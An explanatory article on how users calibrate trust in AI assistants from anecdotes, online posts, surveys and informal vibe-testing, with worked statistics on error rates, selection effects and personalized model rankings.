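# How User Anecdotes and Impressions Shape Trust in AI When Comparative Tests Are Missing

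## What an anecdote can and cannot tell a user about a tool

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions, draft text and write computer code. Most of their answers are usable, but some are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one. Users therefore have to decide how far to rely on an assistant, and often which one to use. The stakes can be high. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that some used chatbots for medical advice and for diet and fitness information, 13% for news and one in ten for emotional support.

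Researchers and companies measure the models behind these products with many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and leaderboards (public rankings of models by benchmark scores or users' votes). But there are few independent tests of the product as served, meaning the model plus whatever search tools, hidden instructions and settings the company adds, on the tasks that ordinary users bring. A shopper for a washing machine can look up a comparative test, in which a laboratory puts several machines through the same loads under the same conditions and publishes all the results. Someone choosing an assistant to help with a tax return usually cannot find such a test. They form a user impression, an overall judgement of the tool, from a few uses of their own and other people's anecdotes. An anecdote is a report of one or a few uses, with no stated rule for which uses get reported.

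### Trust, reliance and calibration

Engineers were studying trust in machines long before chatbots. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, opens with accidents. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. But the review also describes paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

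Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the user of an AI tool then does with its output, which may be to accept it, check it or ignore it. Trust does not always lead to reliance, since an operator can trust a machine but not have time to switch it on. *Trust Us*, a paper that lists Lee and See's definition as one of the two most cited by researchers on trust in AI, places perceived risk between trust and reliance, with a person weighing trust against the risk before forming an intention to rely.

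Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is on the task at hand. Overtrust exceeds what the tool can do, and distrust falls short of it. Suppose assistant A errs in 2% of its answers and assistant B in 5%, with the errors scattered at random. A calibrated user expects one error in fifty answers from A and one in twenty from B. This small difference affects when answers are worth checking. If a check takes five minutes and always catches an error, it saves time on average when the chance of an error, multiplied by the time the error would waste, is more than five minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile when an error would waste more than 250 minutes with A, or more than 100 minutes with B. If an error would waste three hours, users should check B's answers but don't need to check A's.

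Lee and See also describe the resolution and functional specificity of trust. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who trusts a more capable tool and a less capable one equally has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is about right on average. Functional specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions. A user who accepts an assistant's translations but doubts its arithmetic has more functionally specific trust than a user who simply likes the assistant.

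### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Users can't calibrate their trust in a tool without finding out, at least some of the time, when it was wrong. Economists classify the qualities of goods by when buyers can judge them. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates a distinction from Nelson's 1970 work between search and experience qualities. Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before they pay. They can judge experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only through use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards.

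*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses the common example of car repair. The motorist can see that the car runs again but not whether a small adjustment would have worked as well as the new engine. How much a buyer can judge depends on the buyer's expertise. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors may differ from their patients in other ways, but the difference is what one would expect if people who can assess a diagnosis turn down some of the surgery.

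Some qualities of an AI tool, such as price and speed, are plain from the start. Others show when somebody tries the answer, as with a recipe or a short program. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, describe errors that are harder to detect, such as fabricated citations inside a fluent answer, code that fails only in rare conditions, and wrong medical or legal advice that persuades a layperson. In an online experiment, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, gave 1,263 participants an estimation task with advice from an algorithm, and found that the participants could not verify the algorithm's quality. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped them spot its bias but made their decisions worse, while revealing the correct answer after every round improved their decisions. The experiment used one task and one kind of algorithm, and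 the setting differed from a conversation with a chatbot, but it did test the effect of seeing the correct answers, which most chatbot users don't have.

People who have no comparative test of a tool improvise one from what they already know. The blind and low-vision users interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) generally could not verify an AI description of an image or a document, but one of them caught a wrong measurement because they knew the subject. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, 11 participants, nearly half, said they came to trust it more by checking the information it gave. One was impressed that an answer nearly matched what a doctor had said. Checking answers this way is reasonable, but it only works on subjects people already know, and they extend the trust they gain to unfamiliar ones.

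Users notice many errors. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure is a share of people, not an error rate. The number of errors users miss is unknown because many don't check answers consistently. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 29.9% said they regularly check chatbot answers and 35.5% said they rarely or never do. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a press release from the marketing firm Clear Spark Digital, puts the share who check consistently at 17%. Both companies' surveys rely on self-reports, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

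Hidden quality also affects what companies have reason to build. Zhang and colleagues model two providers, one of them more reliable but slower. Reliability adds v to a product's value and slowness subtracts ℓ. Everyone notices the slowness, but only a fraction λ of users can read the evidence of reliability, so the more reliable product's perceived advantage is λv − ℓ. If v is 10, ℓ is 4 and 30% of users can read the evidence, that advantage is −1. At equal prices, the less reliable product then sells better, although the more reliable one is worth 6 more to its users. The model contains no data. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) report experimental evidence of a related misjudgement. Their participants paid more for an algorithm's stock forecasts than for those of experts or peers, though the algorithm forecast no better.

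### What twenty uses can show

Even if users of A and B notice every error, their anecdotes can favor the wrong assistant. The chance of seeing no errors in 20 answers is 0.98 to the 20th power for A, or 67%, and the same calculation gives 36% for B. So after 20 answers, a third of A's users have seen an error, while more than a third of B's users have seen none. If one person from each of these groups compared experiences, they would recommend B, even though it makes errors more often.

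Trying both assistants helps less than a user might hope. A user who asks each one 20 questions will see fewer errors from A about half the time, an equal number from both 35% of the time, and fewer from B 14% of the time.

Statisticians usually plan a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. By that standard, distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 5% error rate takes about 590 checked answers from each assistant, with about 12 errors expected from A and 30 from B. A user who checks ten answers a day would need about two months per assistant, and the company may have changed the product by then.

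A wider gap between the assistants takes far fewer answers to detect. If B erred in 30% of its answers, about 25 answers from each assistant would be enough, and fewer than one in a thousand of B's users would see no error in 20 answers. Personal impressions are a good way to spot tools that are much worse than their rivals. A single well-documented anecdote can also establish that a certain kind of failure happens. If thirty users of each assistant reported all 20 of their outcomes, together they would supply the 600 answers per assistant that no single user has the patience to collect.

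If users notice only half of all errors, the apparent error rates fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%. The number of answers needed doubles to about 1,200 from each tool, so the comparison takes longer. The problem is worse if A's errors are obvious and B's are subtle. If users notice 80% of A's errors and 30% of B's, they experience error rates of 1.6% and 1.5%. The two tools then seem equally good, and no amount of further use will correct the mistake.

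### How much one failure should count

Suppose a user thinks a new assistant is equally likely to be as good as A, which fails 2% of the time, or only as good as B, which fails 5% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of B by how much likelier the evidence is from B than from A. A failure is 2.5 times as likely from B, so one failure raises the probability of B from 50% to 71%. A success is almost as likely from B as from A (95% against 98%), so one success multiplies the odds by 0.97 and lowers the probability from 50% to only 49.2%, and it takes about 30 successes to offset one failure.

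It can therefore be rational for trust to fall faster than it grows, and dropping a tool after one mistake does not by itself prove prejudice against machines. A failure shifts the odds more than a success does because errors are rare. If two tools erred 40% and 60% of the time, a failure and a success would shift the odds by the same factor, 1.5, in opposite directions.

After one failure, the 71% probability of B still leaves a 29% chance that the assistant is as good as A. A second failure would raise the probability of B to 86%, but only if it were unrelated to the first. Ten people sharing the same screenshot have all seen the same failure, so their reports count as one.

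### Which experiences people post

All of this assumes that the user hears about successes and failures at the rates they occur. Online, people choose what to post, and an answer that was merely fine isn't interesting to post about. Suppose users post 10% of failures and 1% of successes. The last column shows what happens if A's users post 30% of their failures, perhaps because they expected more of A.

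| Per 10,000 answers | A | B | A, with 30% of failures posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Failures posted | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Successes posted | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| Complaints as a share of posts | 17% | 34% | 38% |

If users of both assistants have the same posting habits, complaints make up 17% of posts about A and 34% of posts about B. Both assistants look far worse than they are, but a reader can still correctly tell that A is better. If A's users complain more readily than B's, A can look like the worse assistant.

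The odds that a post is a complaint equal the odds that an answer is wrong, multiplied by the tilt, which is the share of failures posted divided by the share of successes posted. The tilt is 10 for both assistants in the first two columns. Since the odds of an error are about 2.6 times as high for B as for A, the ranking flips if A's tilt is more than about 2.6 times B's. Readers cannot see the tilt because posts don't come with a count of the uneventful uses that went unposted. Economists and statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the visible cases are not a fair sample of all cases. More posts would make the 38% more precise but would not correct this distortion.

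Counting complaints instead of taking their share of posts distorts the comparison in a different way, because more popular tools draw more complaints. If users of both tools have the same posting habits, A collects as many complaints as B once people use A two and a half times as much.

### The missing comparison, and other people's tasks

Even a full and honest record of one tool leaves out what would have happened without the tool or with a different one. If assistants A and B both fail on two of every 100 questions, and B alone fails on another three, then two of B's five failures would also have happened with A. A user who switched to A because of one of those two failures learned nothing about which assistant is better. Success stories have the same gap. Someone who wrote a report in two hours with an assistant can only guess how long it would have taken without it or with a different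 one.

Asking both assistants the same questions provides the missing comparison. In this example, about 260 shared questions would be as informative as 590 separate answers from each assistant, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't count in the comparison.

Lee and See note that other people's experience builds a user's trust only so far as the user can link those people's situations to his or her own. Similarly, Nelson says a brand that serves some buyers well will serve others badly. Suppose one question in ten is about tax, and assistant A errs in 11% of tax questions and 1% of all others, while assistant B errs in 5% of both. A's overall error rate is 2% and B's is 5%, so a test that published only the overall figures would send an accountant to A, even though B is better on tax. An anecdote from another accountant might point to B instead. Official scores, like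 anecdotes, may not apply to a user's own tasks, which is one way an impression can be right when a test misleads.

Anecdotes about a tool can mislead because the sample is small, the reporting is selective, the counterfactual is missing, or the experience may not transfer to another person's task. Collecting more reports reliably fixes only the small sample. How much the other three problems distort impressions varies by product, and finding out requires comparing those impressions with measurements.

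## What Reddit users and programmers say their trust in AI rests on

Researchers have studied why people trust AI by categorizing what they write online, surveying them and interviewing them. The findings look inconsistent. Reddit users mostly cite their own use of AI and rarely mention other people's posts, but programmers interviewed for a 2022 study described posts and videos that influenced which tools they tried, what they expected and how carefully they checked the output.

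### The reasons Reddit users give

Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues at Drexel University analysed posts from 39 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) for *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025). The posts date from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to June 2025, and each contains a term such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" or "Claude". The first version of the paper covers 197,618 posts and a revised version covers 230,576, nearly half of them from r/ChatGPT.

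Five paid annotators read each post in a sample of about 3,000 and decided whether it expressed trust, distrust, both or neither towards generative AI or the companies behind it. They then chose one main reason from six categories: personal experience, reports from media or experts, discussions on social media or forums, a general perception of the technology, a general perception of the companies, and the experiences of friends, family or colleagues. The researchers tested language models against these labels and had the best models label the remaining posts.

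The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.33 in the first version and 0.42 in the revised one. A kappa of 0.42 corresponds to two people agreeing on roughly 61% of posts, compared with about a third if they used the four trust labels at random in the proportions found in the sample. Many posts are ambiguous, and the researchers settled disagreements by majority vote.

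Personal experience was the reason in most posts, whether they expressed trust, distrust or both. Media and expert reports came up more often in posts that expressed trust, and views of the companies more often in posts that expressed distrust. Forum discussions and the experiences of acquaintances were rarely the reason. The model that assigned the reasons scored 0.78 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. Its errors probably don't explain why personal experience was so much more common than forum discussions or acquaintances' experiences.

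The method favours personal experience, though. The study recorded only one reason per post. If someone chose an assistant because of a forum thread, used it for a week and then praised it, the post would count as personal experience and the thread's influence would go unrecorded. The annotators also saw only the text, so they could not count influences that the writer left out. A post about the writer's own experience is also an anecdote to its readers, but the study covers only people who write posts and has no data on how those posts affect readers.

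The people posting cared mostly about whether the tool worked. In the first version, the labelling model labelled 91% of the posts that expressed trust, alone or mixed with distrust, as mentioning competence. Among posts that expressed distrust, it labelled 68% as mentioning unreliability and 8% as mentioning malevolence. The model was poor at recognising ethical themes such as integrity, so it may have miscounted them.

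An earlier Drexel study, *The Evolving Meaning of Trust and Risk in Reddit Discourse about ChatGPT* by Gefen, Jabbari and colleagues, tracked which words Reddit users associated with "trust" and found a shift over time from privacy and security towards justice, equity and fairness. This differs from the previous result, but the two may be compatible. A user who writes that ChatGPT fixed a spreadsheet expresses trust without using the word, and people may save the word for larger questions.

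### What the balance of posts can show

In the first version, 29% of posts expressed trust, 28% distrust, 7% both and 36% neither. Distrust was more common than trust just after ChatGPT's launch. Trust grew in mid-2023, after the releases of GPT-4 and Llama 2, and distrust rose around OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023. By 2025 trust was slightly ahead, but that lead is hard to interpret because the model found 92% of the distrustful posts in a test sample and only 77% of the trusting ones.

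The swings around releases could mean that people changed their minds or that different people were posting. A release brings in newcomers, enthusiasts and users whose favourite feature has just changed. Monthly totals can't separate these groups, and the same doubt applies to any wave of Reddit complaints, including those about Claude. Monthly totals also can't separate the effects of events that happen close together, such as the November 2023 conference and the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, less than two weeks later.

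Reddit posts can be evenly split between trust and distrust even if the public isn't. Pessianzadeh and colleagues note that their data are in English and that Reddit's users are younger and more engaged with technology than the general population. The study also counts posts, so one frequent writer can outweigh many occasional ones, and it leaves out people who use a chatbot but never write about it. If users are ten times as likely to post about a failure as about a success, an even split of posts would reflect about ten successes for every failure.

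Comparisons between groups of users are weaker still, because the model inferred who was speaking from the text alone. In the first version, journalists leaned towards trust and ordinary AI users towards distrust. In Drexel University's August 2026 summary, *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, journalists lean towards distrust and AI users are about balanced. Personal experience was the most common reason in both.

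### Do people trust chatbots because they use them?

Surveys can reach people who never post online. For *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 how much they trusted information from chatbots and five other sources. Each person answered for two of six topics, giving about 650 answers per topic.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much | Odds ratio for regular users |
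|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% | 3.39 |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% | 4.17 |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% | 4.54 |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% | 3.64 |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% | 3.27 |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% | 3.52 |

Using a chatbot at least once a week predicted trust far better than age, gender, education or political views. The odds ratios in the last column compare regular users with everyone else. Odds are the chance of trusting divided by the chance of not trusting, so these ratios don't mean that regular users were three or four times as likely to trust chatbots. For legal matters, an odds ratio of 4.54 fits roughly 80% trust among regular users and 46% among the rest, ignoring the other factors, which would make regular users less than twice as likely to trust chatbots.

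This link also affects how far the headline figures apply to the UK as a whole. The respondents came from Prolific, an online platform where people volunteer for studies, and 93% of them had used a chatbot. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which 58% of the UK public had used one and 35% used one weekly. If those weekly users trust chatbots on legal matters at the regular users' rate and everyone else does at the lower rate, the overall figure falls from 69% to about 58%.

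The simplest explanation for the link between use and trust is that use builds trust, because most answers are usable. But trust can also lead to use, since people who expect nonsense from a chatbot have little reason to open one. Some people quit after seeing a chatbot's errors, which leaves regular users who are satisfied or don't notice the errors. Having a job that suits the tool, or liking technology in general, could also raise both use and trust. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a survey taken at a single point in time.

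In a smaller study, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Frequent users rated their trust at an average of 3.43 out of 5, and infrequent users at 2.85. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less than those who didn't (3.06 against 3.35). This survey has the same problem with cause and effect, but the researchers also interviewed four students about how their trust had changed. One came to trust ChatGPT more after checking its answers and finding them accurate or close enough. Another had begun to rely on it for gathering information, but trusted it less after looking up its references and finding that they did not exist.

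Programmers' trust may respond more to good experiences than to bad ones. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which developers' trust rose after positive experiences, while negative ones had no significant effect. A small sample could explain the second result. If the pattern is real, it is the reverse of good calibration, because a calibrated user of a mostly reliable tool would react more to a failure than to a success. In the example of assistants A and B, one failure carried as much evidence as about 30 successes. Users who respond mainly to successes would trust a tool more the longer they used it, even if it never improved.

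Researchers would have to follow the same people from before their first use, including those who stop, to establish the direction of cause. Company records make part of this possible. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, combined usage logs with personnel data on the engineers who could have used the tools. Different factors predicted whether engineers tried the tools and whether they kept using them. The UK survey's category of regular users combines these two steps, so its odds ratios may reflect who starts, who continues, or both.

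### Learning about AI from a source people distrust

Enock and Margetts report that the UK respondents trusted social media substantially less than chatbots on every topic. Yet *Analyzing reddit discourse surrounding generative AI* (Mentzer, Price and Singh, 2024) reports that new users of generative AI frequently turn to social media to share experiences and look for uses. If both are right, people are learning about AI from a source they rate poorly.

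People can have little trust in social media as a source of facts and still be strongly influenced by it when choosing which tools to try. The survey covered subjects such as elections and health, where readers usually can't test what a stranger claims. But someone who reads that a chatbot is good at planning meals can open it and ask for a meal plan. Even readers who don't believe a post can learn from it that a tool exists, or that a certain kind of failure might be worth looking out for. The survey did not cover product recommendations, so it can't confirm this influence.

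There is more evidence of such influence among programmers, who have long asked for help and compared tools online. *What Should I Do?* (2026), a set of guidelines built from the accounts of hundreds of developers, cites research in which peer influence led developers to adopt other tools. That research predates today's AI assistants or concerns different products, so it makes a similar effect plausible for AI but doesn't measure it.

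### How other people's reports shape programmers' trust

The closest look at how this works comes from Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), who interviewed 17 programmers for *It would work for me too* in July and August 2022, just after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became generally available. Copilot and its rivals Tabnine and Kite suggested code as the programmer typed. The researchers recruited on Reddit, Twitter and LinkedIn, and chose people who already read or wrote posts about such tools. The interviews can therefore show how posts influence programmers, but not how many programmers they influence.

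Cheng and colleagues started from Liao and Sundar's MATCH model of how one user comes to trust one AI system. The system has attributes, such as its ability, that make it more or less trustworthy. Its interface reveals some of these through cues, such as how it presents a suggestion. The user interprets the cues with rules of thumb based on, for example, the tool's reputation or their own knowledge of the subject, and then judges how trustworthy the system is.

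The model leaves out other users, and Cheng and colleagues add them in two places. In what they call collective sensemaking, people learn from others' shared experiences what a tool can and can't do, including in situations they haven't faced themselves. In community heuristics, people use signals such as votes and the author's standing to decide whether to accept a particular piece of code.

The programmers found some reports of experience much more persuasive than others. They wanted to see the task, the prompt and the result, preferably on video. One decided to try Copilot after watching somebody work with it on YouTube and thinking "that's how it would work for me too". They preferred examples from real projects with many files over set puzzles. They also wanted to see several programming languages and kinds of task, because a screenshot of one impressive suggestion proved little, and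 enough detail about the setup to repeat the result.

These demands are sensible, because realistic and varied examples make it easier to judge whether someone else's experience will transfer to one's own work. One participant proposed countering selective reporting by leaving Copilot running during ordinary work and showing every suggestion, including the ones the programmer dismissed. But a vivid video is still a single case and doesn't show how often the tool does as well. None of the qualities the programmers looked for provides the missing comparison with another tool, either.

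### Expectations set before the first use

One programmer had read a post claiming that Tabnine wrote 20 to 30% of the code in a file. The programmer expected it to automate much of the work, but found that it mostly finished lines and stopped using it. The claim may well have been true, since finishing lines can add up to a fifth of a file. But the percentage didn't show which parts of the code Tabnine wrote, and the programmer had imagined something more impressive.

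Another programmer watched a video that showed Kite both succeeding and failing, and did not expect it to write whole files. Cheng and colleagues argue that realistic expectations like these protect trust, because users aren't shocked by failures they expect. This helps users calibrate their trust when the failures they expect match the real ones. But if a video makes users too forgiving, they would keep trusting a poor tool for the same reason.

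Reports also helped programmers decide where to trust a tool. One learned from other users that Kite handled some programming languages badly, and used it for only one. Another ignored negative reviews unless they concerned the functions he or she wanted. Their trust had the functional specificity that Lee and See described, and it came partly from strangers' reports. Posts also changed how programmers relied on a tool. After reading about a security breach caused by code from Copilot, one participant resolved to spend more time verifying its suggestions.

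Many of them still based their final judgment on personal use. Some ran informal tests to reproduce a reported failure before believing it. In a companion study, *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2024), Wang, Cheng and colleagues asked 17 developers at a large technology company to collect moments from a week's work when an AI tool had pleased, disappointed or surprised them. These developers based their trust largely on practical benefits such as time saved. One trusted suggestions even when they might not run, because they were easy to fix.

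Together, the two studies suggest why so few Reddit posts name forums as a reason for trust. A post leads someone to a tool, sets an expectation and suggests a task to try. The person then remembers and writes about their own experience with the tool rather than the post. If this is common, personal experience depends more on other people's anecdotes than the Reddit figures imply.

### Why a reader often can't repeat the result

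Many of the programmers wanted to test a report by reproducing the result, but posts rarely gave enough detail. A coding assistant's suggestions depend on the prompt, the surrounding code, the editor's settings and the version of the tool. One participant complained that people don't share their settings, and another that it was impossible to copy the text out of a video.

When a reader tries to reproduce a reported result and fails, they can't tell why. The original report may have been false, the reader's project may have differed in an important way, or the tool may have changed since. The tool may also give different answers to the same prompt, in which case both people are reporting accurately. One participant was inclined to call disputed claims misinformation if nobody could verify them. This protects against invented successes but also dismisses true reports that leave out a necessary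 setting.

Writing a complete report takes a lot of work. One participant stayed up until about seven in the morning preparing a video of Copilot on a complicated project, and others worried about how a public post would make them look. People are more likely to make that effort for a remarkable result than for routine use. The reports that are easiest to check may therefore be among the least typical, while quick posts about everyday use leave out the details a reader would need to check them.

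### What votes and reputations add

Judging a claim by its votes takes less effort. Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Readers vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Participants took an accepted answer as a sign that somebody had run the code and it had worked. They also looked at the author's record and at the discussion below the answer. One participant pointed out that two specialists warning of a security threat could be right even if a thousand votes went the other way.

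The value of a vote as evidence depends on what the voters tested. Everyone who votes on a Stack Overflow answer sees the same code, and those who ran it tested the same thing. Someone who votes for a post about an AI tool may only have enjoyed the story, and even voters who use the tool have used it on different code, with different prompts.

In August 2022 the researchers showed 11 other developers mock-ups that added such signals to Copilot. A pop-up window showed how many users had accepted, edited or rejected a suggestion, broken down by job title. Separate screens let users share short recordings of their work. One developer said that seeing hundreds of other users would increase their trust. Another thought the figures would help mainly when they were extreme, such as when 90% of users had rejected a suggestion. A third often rejected suggestions simply because they were experimenting,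 so a high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean the code is bad.

Several developers also worried that looking at the signals would interrupt their work and use up some of the time the assistant saved. The sessions recorded reactions to mock-ups of features that had not been built, so they did not test whether the signals would calibrate trust by helping developers accept more good code and less bad code. One developer doubted that other people's acceptance of a suggestion was relevant to their own code, where a single bug could make the suggestion useless. This developer most wanted to know how similar the other users' problem was to their own.

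## How users test models for themselves

People who doubt that someone else's experience with a model will apply to their own work can try the model on that work. AI users call this vibe-testing, or judging a model informally with their own prompts and criteria. It can mean asking two chatbots the same question or using a model normally for weeks. Either way, the tester has to decide whether each answer is good.

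### What vibe-testers do

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media and found that 82% had vibe-tested a model and 86% had encountered one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. These figures don't describe users in general, because nearly all the volunteers had a technical background, 92% used AI daily, and people with opinions about benchmarks are more likely to answer a survey about them. The survey also doesn't show whether the scores or the volunteers' impressions were wrong when the two differed.

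The volunteers most often tried tasks from their own work and compared models side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. The survey did not measure how well they could recognise a correct answer.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each one named a model, described a concrete prompt or task, and gave a qualitative judgement. Two language models, chosen by vibe-testing, extracted the relevant passages for the researchers to check. The search terms included words like "feels" and "vibes", so the collection can illustrate what vibe-tests contain but can't show how common they are.

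Itzhak and colleagues draw on these sources to define vibe-testing as evaluation through interaction, in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. For example, a reviewer for the website Tom's Guide asked for an explanation based on cooking for a non-technical audience, and judged the answers partly on how intuitive and familiar they were. Another reviewer could change the prompt, the criteria or both.

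### When the user changes, so does the winner

The researchers automated a vibe-test for programming to see whether these personal choices affect which model ranks higher. They wrote four user profiles, ranging from a student with little experience who wants clear, well-explained code to an advanced developer who wants efficient code and few words. A language model rewrote benchmark problems in each user's voice, adding that user's context and preferences. As a control, the researchers also made rewrites that changed only the wording, for example by putting "Perform the following task:" in front.

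Two models answered every version. If only one answer passed the benchmark's automatic tests, it won. Otherwise, language models acting as judges compared the answers from the user's point of view on qualities such as clarity, and the researchers weighted each quality by its importance to that user. They gave the judges each pair in both orders, because order can affect the verdict.

One match was between GPT-5.1, a commercial model OpenAI released in November 2025, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate on 100 problems.

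| User profile | Original prompts | Control rewrites | Personalised rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The original prompts were the same for all four profiles, so the gap between 3% and 91% comes entirely from the criteria. GPT-5.1 tended to give a terse solution, which suited the developer, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. The beginner's criteria stayed the same across the top row, so the rise from 3% to 77% comes from the prompts, as GPT-5.1 gave the beginner what they wanted once the prompt described it.

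Very little of this was about correctness. When the researchers counted a comparison as a tie whenever both programs passed the tests, 94% of the comparisons on original prompts were ties. A benchmark that counted only working programs would have given the models about the same score and not measured a difference that mattered to all four users.

The size of the effect depends on which models are compared. For the beginner, Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 48% to 93% against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, while Qwen3-32B stayed at 54% against the smaller Qwen3-14B.

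### How far to believe the reversal

GPT-5.1's 77% win rate for the beginner dropped to 40% when Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 no longer served as a judge. That was still well above its 4% on the original prompts in the same setting, but below 50%. Itzhak and colleagues think the missing judge is a likely reason for the drop. Their other results suggest that the change of rewriter mattered more. With the first set of rewrites, the only judge that wasn't also a contestant gave GPT-5.1 a 72% win rate. Even if GPT-5.1 had voted for itself every time, the other two judges must have averaged about 65% for the overall figure to reach 77%.

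Human judges did not confirm the reversal either. Six graduate students compared pairs of answers from the point of view of a beginner or an advanced developer. On original prompts, they agreed with the model judges about 89% of the time, although the researchers had favoured pairs on which those judges agreed with each other. On personalised prompts, the students agreed with the model judges half the time and with one another only 40% of the time. They found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them. With so few comparisons, the low agreement on personalised prompts could mean that the model judges were biased or just that the task was too hard.

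The beginner and developer profiles in this experiment were also generated by a language model. The researchers built one profile from a real beginner's Reddit posts, and GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 4% to 68% on 25 problems, but language models still did the judging. Every test was a single programming request and one reply, whereas many people judge a model over a long conversation. The experiment makes it plausible that personal prompts and criteria can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't show how often they do so for real people.

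### How much real users disagree

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared individual users' rankings of models with the ranking from everyone's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompt. It covered 115 users who had each taken part in at least 25 comparisons, and based each user's ranking on that user's votes alone. The average correlation between the individual and overall rankings was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for turning pairwise choices into a ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

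They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model, but each user cast too few votes to support that. The users asked 59 questions on average and the data set covers 20 models, so each model appeared about six times in a typical user's record. Even if all users had identical tastes and the models' true win rates were spread evenly from 25% to 75%, six comparisons per model would produce individual rankings that correlate only about 0.6 with the true one. Much of the gap between 0.43 and 1 could therefore be chance. The 0.04 figure comes from the same votes as the 0.43, so it probably reflects the method more than the users. With so few votes, the Bradley-Terry model assigns extreme scores to any AI model that happened to win or lose every comparison.

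In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how widely users' tastes vary, then simulated users with tastes drawn from that range. They did not try to rank models from one person's votes. For 53% of the simulated users, the best of ten models was different from the average user's best. Users often had opposite preferences. For example, the average user slightly preferred an answer with a table, but 42% preferred the same answer without one.

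Switching models gained these users little. If each user always used their own best model, they would prefer its answers to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the favourite on average, 55% of the time. A figure of 50% would mean no gain. Choosing each user's model based on 40 past votes lowered the figure to 53%. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro what the user liked worked much better, at 68%. Much of that gain came from links, which counted in an answer's favour whether or not they worked, but the figure was still 61% when links counted for nothing. This fits the beginner's result in the programming experiment. Users who dislike a model's style may gain more by describing what they want than by looking for another model.

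These percentages are predictions from estimated tastes, not new votes. The method also can't distinguish lasting differences between people from shifts in what one person wants between questions. If tastes shift much between questions, 40 past votes are an even poorer guide.

### When an impression deserves more weight than a score

A benchmark score is an average over tasks that somebody else chose. *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (ezyang, 2025) notes that Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro with scores on contest problems, teaching exercises and bug fixes, which cover only a small part of what programmers want from a model. Those tasks are even less like an accountant's work. In the earlier example of assistants A and B, the assistant with the lower overall error rate was worse on tax. An accountant could detect a large gap like that with a few dozen questions from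 their own work, but not with any number of contest problems.

Impressions also cover qualities that the user is best placed to judge. Only the sender can decide whether a letter sounds like them, and a programmer's judgment of whether a piece of code suits the project is a better guide than any leaderboard. The survey volunteers said that benchmarks most often miss how well a model fits their workflow and style. If two models are about equally accurate, it is reasonable to choose between them based on these qualities.

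Users are the authority on what they like, but not on facts such as whether a tax deduction exists. They are much worse at judging whether an answer is correct than at knowing whether they like it.

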